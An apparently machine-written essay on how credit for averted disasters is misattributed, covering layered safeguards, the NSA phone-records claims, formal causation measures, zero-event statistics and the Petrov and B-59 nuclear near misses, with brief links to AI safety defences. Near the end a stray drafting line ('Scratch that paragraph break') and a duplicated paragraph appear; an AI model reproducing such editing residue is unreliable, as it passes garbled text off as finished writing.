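# How credit for averted disasters gets misattributed, and what that means for judging AI safety measures

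## What must be known before a safeguard can be given credit

When a danger passes without harm, people usually name something that stopped it, such as an alert officer, a safety valve or a surveillance programme. Giving this credit means making a causal claim that a particular safeguard prevented a particular harm. A safeguard is anything people put in place to prevent, detect or limit harm, whether a device, a rule, a person's duty or, for an AI system, a training method or a monitor of its behaviour. Because the harm never occurred, nobody can examine it, and the claim is often wrong or unproven, even though several parties sometimes make it at once.

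In an invented case, the pressure in a storage tank at a chemical plant climbs one night and an alarm sounds. The operator on duty presses a switch to shut the inlet valve. As a backup, an automatic cut-off is set to shut the same valve at a slightly higher pressure. The pressure falls and there is no accident. A month later the company gives the operator an award and buys more alarms of the same make.

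Whether she averted an explosion depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Was a disaster on its way?
2. Would something else have stopped it?
3. Which safeguard in fact acted?

Perhaps the gauge was reading high, or the pressure would have levelled off well below what the tank could bear. In either case, there was no explosion to avert. Perhaps the cut-off was working, and the tank would have survived even if the operator had done nothing. Or perhaps the cut-off had rusted open years ago, and she was the only safeguard. The plant's log might even show that the pressure reached the cut-off's setting and the valve closed two seconds before she touched the switch.

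If someone kept a log, it can show which safeguard acted. It can't show whether a disaster was coming or whether the backup would have held, because these are counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Engineers can investigate them indirectly by testing the cut-off or calculating the tank's strength, but an investigator may know exactly what the operator did and when, and still have no idea whether it mattered. Lawyers and philosophers have formal tests of causation for such cases, but applying them requires knowing the counterfactual facts.

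The night at the plant would normally be called a near miss, meaning an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, whether because of a safeguard or luck. Researchers sometimes use the term more loosely. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, a paper on organizations such as nuclear operators that must keep disasters very rare, gives the general definition as an unintentional and potentially preventable deviation from a goal or standard, with a neutral outcome. Anyone who says an event could have ended in serious harm has already taken a view on whether a disaster was possible, which is harder to establish than whether a deviation occurred.

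### Layered safeguards

The plant had an alarm, an operator and a cut-off because hazardous industries rarely rely on a single barrier. They use layered safeguards, arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The Swiss cheese model is the usual way to picture this arrangement, and *Human error* (2000), by the Manchester psychologist James Reason, presents its best-known form. Each layer, such as an automatic shutdown, a pilot or a written procedure, is a slice of cheese with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no damage because the next slice stops the hazard. Harm occurs when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

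Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system, like the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers introduced earlier, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, and they can lie dormant for years. According to *Good and bad reasons*, a history of the model by Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), the drawing began in 1987 on a paper napkin in a pub. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched overlapping planes, and Reason added the holes.

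The model's main limit is that holes can line up for a shared reason. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objected that it assumes the barriers are independent. An example in Dung and Mai (2025), *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose ten safeguards each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing. Those nine would still have been in place every time things went well, so the record would show ten layers and a long run of safety.

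Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or condition defeats several safeguards together. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) mentions a real case in which a nuclear bomb fell from an aircraft that was breaking up, and the break-up disabled two of the bomb's four safety mechanisms at once. Reason's theory allows for this, since a single bad decision by managers can weaken several defences, and a 1993 version of his model has an arrow running straight from management to the barriers. The famous Swiss cheese drawing leaves this out. Reason said that no crucial experiment could refute the model and that he had never intended it as a scientific model on that level. That seems the right way to take it, because the model helps an investigator decide where to look but doesn't show how much each slice contributed.

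AI developers and their advisers have adopted the same design. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence for general-purpose AI, by analogy with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which greatly reduce infection together although none is fully effective alone. Independence is hard to achieve. In a theoretical analysis without measured failure rates, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm against seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of those conditions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a more severe version of this problem. If AI models with the same origins write a piece of software, defend it and test it, a flaw in their shared blind spot enters during writing and gets past both defence and testing.

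Even people who use the Swiss cheese model at work disagree about what its slices represent. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 health-care quality professionals who said they were familiar with the model. Sixty-one took a slice to be a barrier that protects patients from harm, as Reason meant it. Only 14 recognized that a slice can also be a procedure that softens the consequences of an error. The respondents were volunteers and the questionnaire was untested, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the gap is wide, and it suggests that people are likely to overlook safeguards that work after something has already gone wrong when they assign credit.

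In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of geese, lost almost all thrust and ditched on the Hudson River in New York. All 155 people aboard survived. The popular account credits the captain, Chesley Sullenberger. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*, named four contributions to survival: the decisions and teamwork of the flight crew, the cabin crew's evacuation, the closeness and quick response of rescuers, and the "fortuitous" use of an aircraft equipped for long flights over water. Regulations did not require rafts on a flight to Charlotte. The board's chairwoman, Deborah Hersman, called the crew's heroism "necessary but not sufficient", as Medill (2010) reported, and thought that without the extra equipment the cold water would probably have caused more casualties. Her judgement was well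 informed, but it concerned a ditching that never took place. The good outcome could also have hidden a safeguard that was weaker than its certification suggested. The Federal Aviation Administration had approved the aircraft's ditching certification without establishing whether pilots could meet its conditions with no engine thrust.

### How attribution goes wrong

Leaving safeguards out is a fairly mild mistake compared with crediting the wrong one. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under section 215 of the Patriot Act. Defenders of the agency responded with a handout headed *54 Attacks in 20 Countries Thwarted By NSA Collection*. That total covered both the phone records programme and a separate one, under section 702 of the foreign intelligence law, that monitors communications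 overseas. The handout's lead example was a 2009 plot against the New York subway, and the investigation of that plot began with section 702 monitoring of al-Qaeda members abroad.

Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, had read the classified list behind the claim. At the committee's July 2013 hearing on *Strengthening Privacy Rights and National Security*, he said that the list was evidence for the overseas programme and did not show that the phone records had stopped even several plots. The Washington Times (2013) reported that by October the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, had conceded that the phone database had foiled one plot or perhaps two. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, had access to classified briefings. In his *Statement* to the House Judiciary Committee, its chairman, David Medine (2014), reported that the board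 had found no threat to the United States in which the phone records made "a concrete difference" to an investigation, and that the phone programme largely duplicated the FBI's own work. Two of the five members disagreed with parts of the board's analysis.

Some of the 54 cases illustrate a different error, crediting a safeguard when no disaster was coming. "These weren't all plots and they weren't all foiled," Leahy told Alexander. In a milder example from Medine's statement, the board knew of one case in seven years in which the phone records had arguably helped identify an unknown terrorism suspect, and that man was not planning an attack.

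People can also mistake luck for a safeguard. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, other shuttle flights had returned with eroded seals in their booster rockets and signs that hot gas had leaked past them. Managers kept approving launches, in part because those flights had ended safely. In an appendix to the Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so the damage was a warning that nobody understood how the seals were behaving. He compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first pull of the trigger is little comfort for the next.

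The remaining error is the opposite one, denying credit to prevention that worked. It comes from the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention leaves no visible harm and so makes the danger look exaggerated. Governments acted against both the ozone hole and acid rain, but in 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that people no longer talk about either and suggested that neither had ever been much of a threat. The year-2000 computer problem is a more contested example.

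A year without a disaster is to be expected if a safeguard worked, but also if there was no danger in the first place, so the paradox doesn't prove that prevention works. The same uneventful record can lead people to credit a safeguard against a danger that didn't exist or to dismiss a safeguard against a real one. Only independent evidence about the danger can show which mistake they are making.

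### Money, trust and the missing comparison

These errors matter because people use credit to decide which safeguards to maintain. The invented company bought more alarms. If it had also stopped servicing the automatic cut-off, it would have spent money on one safeguard and let the other decay without knowing which one the tank depended on. Malaria control programmes have often been allowed to weaken in a similar way. *Malaria resurgence*, a systematic review, covers 75 resurgences of the disease, and in 68 of them the suggested causes included a weakened control programme. Shortage of funds played a part in 37 of those 68, complacency and other poor execution in 32, and deliberate decisions to stop the work in 17. The pattern fits the preparedness paradox well, but the evidence is weaker than these totals suggest. Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes were supported by in-depth analysis, and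 a review of resurgences leaves out programmes that shrank without one.

Elected officials face the same incentives. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending with American election returns and found that voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness. Yet the paper estimates that a dollar of preparedness prevents about fifteen dollars of later damage. It concludes that this voting pattern leads governments to underinvest in preparedness.

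Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the usual reading of that result, which is that the public does not care about prevention. When respondents to their two large surveys were asked to choose, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's summary, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). The sample was not random, and respondents gave up nothing by stating a preference, but the researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention pass as often as other measures do. They suggest that voters can prefer prevention and still not reward it because they seldom hear about it, whereas relief follows an event already in the news. If Gilens and colleagues are right, the problem is more one of attribution than of preference, and better evidence about what prevention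 achieved might change how people vote. Managers also complain that prevention goes unrewarded, and Repenning and Sterman (2001) titled their paper on process improvement in companies *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*.

One remedy is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the safeguard. The commission on the September 11 attacks had recommended that the government show that a power "actually materially enhances security", and Medine's board applied this standard to the phone records programme. The board found that the programme did not meet it and recommended ending the programme. When the board later examined the successor programme, the useful measure was how much the FBI had learned only from that programme. Setzer (2020) wrote in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that two of the 15 intelligence reports that drew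 on the call records gave the FBI unique information, and that one of those two led only to a check on a person and no further action. However, a strict auditor who demanded a unique contribution would cut a backup that duplicates another safeguard, because the backup contributes nothing unique until the other one fails.

Wrong credit is hard to correct because nobody observes the world without the safeguard. After an accident, investigators can compare what the defences should have done with what they did, but nobody investigates a success. The organisational theorist Karl Weick, whom Reason quotes, called reliability "a dynamic non-event" because people keep a system safe by constant small adjustments, and the result draws no attention. Later events can also reinforce a mistaken belief about a safeguard. If a useless measure gets the credit for averting a danger that was never there, the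 next quiet year will seem to confirm that it works. If a company drops a safeguard that mattered and a backup happens to hold, the safeguard will look unnecessary.

Occasionally a safeguard lapses, and researchers can compare outcomes with and without it. *Impact of a one-year interruption to vector control on Bioko Island* examines such a lapse in mosquito control in Equatorial Guinea. Few officials would suspend a safeguard just to learn from the result, so the evidence more often comes from records held by the organisation claiming the credit. The NSA's list of 54 cases was classified, and the claim for its phone-records programme shrank only after senators and an outside board had read the files.

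## Theory: dividing credit among safeguards that overlap

Disputes like the one over the NSA's phone records depend on facts that outsiders cannot see. But full information would not always settle them, because several reasonable rules for dividing credit among overlapping safeguards can produce different results from the same facts.

In an invented example, three safeguards, A, B and C, face 1,000 dangerous events. Working alone, A would stop 90% of them, B 80% and C 50%, and their failures are independent. They act in that order, so B meets only the events that A misses, and C only those that both miss. The log records that A stopped 900 events, B stopped 80 of the remaining 100, C stopped 10 of the last 20, and 10 ended in harm.

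The percentages also supply what no real log contains, namely what the backups would have done:

| Safeguards that would stop the event | Events | Safeguard that acts |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 360 | A |
| A and B only | 360 | A |
| A and C only | 90 | A |
| A only | 90 | A |
| B and C only | 40 | B |
| B only | 40 | B |
| C only | 10 | C |
| None | 10 | None |

### The but-for test

The but-for test, the standard test of causation in law, credits a safeguard only if harm would have occurred without it. By this test, A gets credit for the 90 events that only A would stop, B for 40 and C for 10. These figures are also the safeguards' marginal contributions, meaning the extra harm that would occur if one were removed and the others kept. With all three in place, 10 events end in harm. That number would rise to 100 without A, 50 without B and 20 without C.

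The marginal contributions add up to 140, yet the safeguards together stop 990 events. In each of the other 850, at least two safeguards would each have been enough, so each one fails the test because another would have stopped the event anyway. Taken literally, the test implies that those 850 escapes had no cause, although all of them would have ended in harm without any safeguards.

Overdetermination means that two or more safeguards were each enough to prevent the harm. The causes may work side by side. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives an example in which lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. In pre-emption, by contrast, one safeguard acts before another that would have acted. All 850 events are cases of pre-emption, since A, B and C work in sequence.

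Judges and philosophers have both had to allow for such cases. In 2014 the US Supreme Court required but-for causation before a drug dealer could receive a longer sentence for a customer's death, but it limited the ruling to drugs that were not enough to kill on their own. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a theory of causation based on counterfactuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, he later revised it quite radically because of doubts about how it handled pre-emption.

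### Halpern and Pearl's definition

If A stopped an event before it reached B, most people would say that A prevented the harm. In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation that implies the same. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. Many rival theories share its basic strategy, which Andreas and Günther (2022) describe as repeating the but-for test under a chosen contingency, such as the backup not acting.

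In the 2015 version, something is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. It happened, and so did the outcome.
2. If one changes it while holding some set of other facts as they actually were, the outcome changes. The set may be empty.
3. It contains nothing superfluous.

Take one event that both A and B would stop, and ignore C. Let A = 1 mean that A works and B = 1 that B works. The rest follows from three equations:

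- A stops the event if A works: SA = A.
- B stops it if B works and A has not already done so: SB = B × (1 − SA).
- Harm occurs if neither stops it: H = (1 − SA) × (1 − SB).

In fact both work, so SA = 1, SB = 0 and H = 0. Setting A to 0 and letting everything else follow changes SB to 1, and H stays 0, so A fails the but-for test. But setting A to 0 while holding SB at its actual value of 0 makes H = 1, so A counts as a cause. B does not, because SA is 1 whatever B does, and changing B never changes H, whichever facts are held at their actual values. Under this definition, A gets credit for 900 of the 1,000 events, B for 80 and C for 10, the same as in the log.

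The odd step is holding SB at 0, which means imagining that A fails and that B, though in working order, does nothing. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) concedes that fixing facts like this "seems at first somewhat *ad hoc*". Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, complains that the debate has been almost entirely about how to ignore a backup and hardly at all about why anyone should. His answer is that people are seldom sure their causal model is right. If B might not have stepped in, harm might have followed A's failure, and A deserves credit for that reason. This seems the best defence of the definition as a rule for safeguards, since nobody has seen an idle backup work on the occasion in question. It gives less support to crediting A alone when engineers have tested B thoroughly.

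Dangers that were never real are also hard to handle. In a standard counterexample, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it, and the victim lives. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the antidote caused the survival because it would have mattered if there had been poison. The 2015 version avoids this result by allowing only actual facts as contingencies, and there was no poison. Under that version, though, the antidote and the absence of poison together still count as a cause.

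In a variant, the assassin adds the poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Under all three versions, the bodyguard then gets credit for saving a life he put at risk. A safety net that led climbers to try a harder route would get credit in the same way. Halpern addresses this by excluding comparisons with abnormal situations, but someone then has to judge what is normal.

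The verdict can also change with the model's level of detail. Under the 2015 version, the lightning and the match are each only part of the cause of the forest fire. If the investigator adds variables for how the fire started, each becomes a cause in its own right. Halpern regards this as a strength, because the choice of variables reflects what the investigator cares about. But two investigators who agree on every fact can still assign credit differently. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the Halpern–Pearl account as still the most influential, though counterexamples and new definitions keep appearing and some authors have stopped looking for a single definition. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and hopes only to show that his is useful.

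### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley values

Under the definitions so far, something either is a cause or isn't. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern make causation a matter of degree. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before the outcome depended on any one vote, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, the outcome already depends on each winning vote, so each of those voters has degree 1.

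If we ignore the order in which the safeguards act, each one gets a degree of 1/3 for an event that all three would stop. When only two would stop it, each of those two gets 1/2. A's degrees over all events add up to 360/3 + 360/2 + 90/2 + 90, or 435. B's total is 360 and C's is 195.

The measure is directly useful in engineering. A component with degree 1 can bring the system down alone, while a degree of 1/3 means that the system would survive any two failures. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) also reviews experiments in which the measure was better than a simple counterfactual model at predicting how people assign responsibility.

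It is still sensitive to which details the model includes, however. If the model includes the fact that A acted first, A's degree can rise from 1/2 to 1, because one can hold B's inaction fixed without changing anything that happened. Chockler and Halpern allow for ruling out this contingency as unreasonable, since it requires a working backup to fail. Ruling it out brings A's degree back to 1/2. Degrees also don't have to add up to one. The eleven voters, at 1/6 each, have a total of 11/6.

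Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what a person could have expected. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The same distinction applies to credit, so a manager who installs a sensible backup deserves some credit for the decision even if the backup never has to act.

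Shapley values always divide the whole total. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 for sharing out gains that several people had made together. To find A's value, one adds the safeguards in every possible order and averages what A contributes:

- In the two orders where A comes first, it stops 900 events.
- After B alone, it adds 180.
- After C alone, it adds 450.
- In the two orders where it comes last, it adds 90.

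The average is (900 + 900 + 180 + 450 + 90 + 90)/6 = 435. The same calculation gives 360 for B and 195 for C.

These match the summed degrees of responsibility because, in this example, both methods split each stopped event equally among the safeguards that would have stopped it. The methods can give different results in other cases. In the 11–0 election, each voter has a Shapley value of 1/11 but a degree of responsibility of 1/6. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives a case with three players in which either player 1 or player 2 is enough when combined with player 3. All three have a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. Shapley values would give player 3 two thirds and the others one sixth each.

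The main argument for Shapley values is Young's 1985 theorem, which *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) applies to blame. Shapley values are the only method that distributes the entire total, treats interchangeable members alike, and never lowers a member's share when its contribution to every possible group rises. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) objects that whoever contributes most to a joint task may also receive most of the blame when it goes wrong, which many people would find unfair. A more practical difficulty for safeguards is that the average includes arrangements the plant will never use, such as C working alone.

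### Which figure suits which decision

| Safeguard | Events stopped in the log | Extra harms if removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 435 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 360 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 195 |
| Total | 990 | 140 | 990 |

The three columns differ because they measure different things about the same events. The log records which safeguard acted. An investigator needs that record to reconstruct a particular night, and a manager can use it to plan workloads or to notice that a safeguard has stopped acting. But it is a poor measure of merit because it depends on each safeguard's place in the sequence. If the plant reversed the order, the log would show C stopping 500 events, B 400 and A 90, and the same 10 would still get through.

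The marginal contribution is the right figure for deciding whether to drop one safeguard and keep the rest. Engineers measure it by ablation, running a system with one component removed. It holds for only one removal at a time. Dropping B and C together would let through 90 more events, though their marginal contributions add up to only 50. Dropping A and B together would let through 490 more, though theirs add up to only 130. Removing C also doubles B's marginal contribution from 40 to 80, so an auditor who cuts safeguards for lack of a unique contribution has to recalculate after each cut.

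Shapley values suit the division of a fixed sum, such as a bonus or a shared bill, among the teams that run the safeguards, especially when no team chose its place in the order. They are a bad guide for deciding which safeguards to cut. C's value of 195 is nearly twenty times what the plant would lose by removing C, and 167 of the 195 comes from orders in which C goes first.

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) draws a related distinction between decision, which is about what would follow from an action, and attribution, which is about whether one past event happened because of another. Marginal contributions are suited to decisions, while the log and the Shapley values are suited to attribution. Someone who defends A's budget by pointing out that it stopped 900 events is treating an answer about attribution as if it were an answer about the budget decision.

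### Estimating necessity and sufficiency from records

Outside an invented example, nobody has the table of what each backup would have done. At best there are records of how often events end safely with a safeguard and without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much such records can show. They use three quantities, which for a safeguard are:

- The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that harm would have occurred without the safeguard, given that the safeguard was there and no harm occurred.
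- The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that the safeguard would have prevented the harm, given that it was absent and harm occurred.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS, is the chance that an event would end safely with the safeguard and in harm without it.

Let p₁ be the share of events that end safely with the safeguard and p₀ the share that end safely without it. Under two assumptions, the formulas are:

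PNS = p₁ − p₀

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

One assumption is that the events that occur with the safeguard in place are similar to those that occur without it, which would be false if a company installed it only at its most dangerous sites. The other is that the safeguard never causes a harm that would not otherwise have happened.

With B and C in place, 99% of events end safely with A and 90% without it. A's PNS is therefore 9%, its PN about 9% and its PS 90%. B's PN is about 4% and its PS 80%, and C's are 1% and 50%. So a critic who says the plant would usually have been safe without A is right, and so is a defender who says A would have stopped nine out of ten of the harms that occur without it.

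If a safeguard can sometimes do harm, even a perfect experiment gives only a range for PN. Suppose that 60% of events end safely without the safeguard and 80% with it. It might have prevented 20 disasters in every 100 events and caused none, or prevented 40 and caused 20. Both cases produce the same data, so PN could be anywhere from 25% to 50%. Knowing more about the mechanism can narrow such ranges, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even partial knowledge of the causal structure can help.

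Courts face the same problem when they assign blame for harm. They have often held an exposure responsible if it more than doubled the risk. Their reasoning is that the probability of causation must then exceed one half, provided that the exposed and unexposed groups are comparable. Dawid and Musio point out that an exposure that less than doubles the risk may still be more likely than not to have caused the harm in a given case.

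Dawid and Musio's deeper objection is that we partly choose what the world without the cause would have been like. American states sued tobacco companies for the extra health costs caused by hiding the dangers of smoking. But if the companies had disclosed those dangers, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, and might have cost the health services more. The states' claim makes sense only if one imagines people who lived just as long but in better health. Dawid and Musio call such choices "a matter of imagination rather than science". Anyone who asks what would have happened without safeguard A also has to choose what to imagine, for instance whether operators who knew that A was missing would have watched the gauges more closely.

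### When two safeguards share a weakness

The analysis so far leaves out common-cause failures, which can arise when safeguards share a design, an installer, a maintenance crew or a room. The simplest engineering treatment, described in PTC's software manual under *Beta Factor Model*, assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group at once.

A milder version is enough to change the example's results. A still misses 100 of the 1,000 events and B still misses 200, but both now rely on the same sensor. As a result, B misses 80 of the 100 events that A misses, up from 20 when their failures were independent. C remains independent and stops half of the events that reach it.

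| Safeguard | Log, before and after | Extra harms if removed, before and after | Shapley value, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900, 900 | 90, 60 | 435, 415 |
| B | 80, 20 | 40, 10 | 360, 340 |
| C | 10, 40 | 10, 40 | 195, 205 |
| Events ending in harm | 10, 40 | | |

Four times as many events now end in harm. Testing each safeguard by itself would reveal nothing wrong, since A would still stop 90%, B 80% and C 50%. The marginal contributions of B and C have changed places, so a manager who had planned to save money by dropping C should now drop B. The Shapley values are almost the same as before, so anyone relying on them would miss the change.

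B's count in the log has fallen from 80 to 20, which is a clue to the shared weakness. Rare failures seldom leave such a clear trace, so regulators have to infer the weakness. When inspectors find one deficient component at a nuclear plant, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, raises its estimate of the chance that the same deficiency could have affected the system's redundant components. In its experience, this adjustment is often a substantial part of the risk it assigns to the finding.

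### What a record without disasters can show

For the worst harms there may be no failures to count. After n independent trials without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the probability of disaster per trial is about 3/n, as long as n is more than 30. This is called the rule of three. If each trial has a probability p of disaster, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero.

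A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a death rate above 3%. To rule out a rate above one in a million, she would need three million operations without a death. For disasters that can happen once a year, 80 years without one are consistent, at the same confidence level, with a rate as high as about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the probability of at least one disaster in another 80 years would be 95%.

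A quiet record is even weaker evidence for a particular safeguard. Suppose a disaster would strike once a century on average without it. Even if the safeguard did nothing, there would be an 82% chance of twenty quiet years, so such a record is only slight evidence that the safeguard is perfect rather than useless. 

Scratch that paragraph break; the final paragraph is:

A quiet record is even weaker evidence for a particular safeguard. Suppose a disaster would strike once a century on average without it. Even if the safeguard did nothing, there would be an 82% chance of twenty quiet years, so such a record is only slight evidence that the safeguard is perfect rather than useless. Quiet periods also count as trials only when the safeguards were needed. If a plant has run safely for 1,000 nights but the pressure rose dangerously on only ten of them, its safeguards have had ten trials, and their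 combined failure rate could be as high as 26%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as a tool for decisions because its pessimism compounds when someone combines several bounds, and because it can make comparisons incoherent. For example, a new operation with no deaths in 50 patients gets a maximum risk of 6%, while an older one with two deaths in 100 might be recorded as 2%. The first number is an upper bound and the second is an estimate, so they do not show that the older operation is safer.

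The rule also requires independent trials with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. Testing a thousand identical valves on one mild afternoon does not provide a thousand independent trials of how valves behave in a frost. An old record also does not carry over when the system changes. If A, B and C had met 1,000 dangerous events without harm, the upper bound would be about three in 1,000. If an engineer then connected A and B to the same sensor, that bound would apply only to the old system.

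## Archives: the officers said to have prevented nuclear war

People who credit a safeguard with preventing nuclear war usually cite a single night. In the three widely known cases, the credit goes to an officer who doubted an alarm or an order. Historians have memoirs and interviews for these cases, and sometimes ships' logs or military instructions, but the evidence doesn't support any of the stories as people usually tell them.

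### Petrov and the satellite alarm, September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and engineer, was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, followed by as many as four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right; the satellites had picked up sunlight on high clouds.

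He later gave several reasons for his judgement. He had learned to expect an all-out American strike, and five missiles seemed an illogical way to begin one. The satellite system was new, the alert had passed through 30 layers of verification too quickly, and ground radar had found nothing. Even so, he said in a 2013 interview that he had never been sure.

The nuclear security organisation NTI titles its account *The Man Who Saved the World*, although the text says only that he "may have" done so. In the popular version, war depended on whether Petrov passed the warning on. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, questioned this in *Man who saved world* when Petrov received a German peace prize in 2013. He noted that the decision to launch a counterstrike belonged to Soviet leaders, although a television documentary implied that a warning from Petrov would have triggered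 one.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet and Russian nuclear weapons, made the fullest case against the popular version in 2022, on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever missiles and submarines survived. The popular version assumes that the Soviet Union was instead prepared to launch on warning, which means firing missiles as soon as sensors report an attack. The American system worked that way, and Podvig thinks people assume the Soviet one did too. In his view, Soviet geography made launch on warning more or less impossible even if the country's leaders had wanted it.

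During the 1980s the Soviet military was also working towards an option called launch under attack, in which some missiles could be launched while warheads were already destroying others. This was possible because even a well-coordinated strike can't hit every target at the same moment. Podvig argues that under either plan, commanders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching anything. A satellite alarm could at most produce a preliminary command, which readied the forces to retaliate.

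The computer also sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically once it had classified a signal as a launch, especially if it had detected more than one missile. At least three levels above Petrov's centre assessed alarms: the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that someone at one of them would have recognised the alarm as false.

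That certainty seems too strong, because all three levels would have been looking at the output of the same faulty system, so a single fault could have misled them all. They did have some independent evidence, since the radars that showed Petrov nothing would have shown his superiors nothing either. Waiting for explosions is a much better safeguard against a shared fault, because sunlight could not have imitated a nuclear detonation.

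Podvig concedes that "we simply don't know what would have happened if he [Petrov] kept silence," or if Petrov had confirmed the attack. This fits the rest of his argument if he is confident about the launch rules but less sure how frightened people would have behaved. A preliminary command might itself have been dangerous at a time of high tension, weeks before the NATO exercise Able Archer 83.

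Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, judged the danger to be greater. In earlier interviews, he said that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if their officers had told them an attack was under way and they had only a couple of minutes to decide. He described the whole Soviet system as nervous, on hair-trigger alert and prone to mistakes. The Russian mission to the United Nations supported Podvig's view in 2006, stating that neither country would even consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single source, though a government has an obvious interest in saying so. On procedure, Podvig is more convincing because he explains what each command did and who could issue it, whereas Blair mostly described a state of mind. But neither man could know what the leadership would have done.

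Petrov said his colleagues were all professional soldiers and would have reported a launch, which is one reason to think it mattered that he was on duty. If he was right, the next man on the roster would have sent a different report up the chain, though the General Staff would not necessarily have responded differently.

The written record of the night is poor. Petrov recalled that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to describe the incident in the war diary. One semi-official Soviet history places what seems to be the same false alarm in July, which Podvig suspects is an error. Podvig still sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account of his actions, which he praises. The designers were proud that computers, not people, made the assessment, so it took courage to call the next command centre and insist that the computer was wrong. As far as Podvig knows, Petrov never claimed to have averted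 a war.

How much credit Petrov keeps depends partly on how the rule about waiting for explosions is described. If it counts as one more safeguard, then Petrov pre-empted it and would get the credit under Halpern and Pearl's definition. If it counts as part of how Soviet forces normally worked, there was no launch on its way for him to prevent. Podvig's evidence supports both descriptions equally well.

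### Submarine B-59, October 1962

On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships cornered B-59, one of four diesel submarines the Soviet Union had sent towards Cuba. Unknown to the Americans, each carried a nuclear torpedo. In the familiar version of the story, the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, wants to fire the torpedo, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, agrees. Under the rules, they also need a third officer's consent. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happens to be aboard, and he refuses.

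The story reached a wide public in October 2002, at a conference in Havana. Thomas Blanton directed the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents, and the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quoted him as saying, "The sound bite here is that a guy named Arkhipov saved the world." The British pacifist newspaper Peace News repeats a version with "lesson" instead of "sound bite", and he may have said both.

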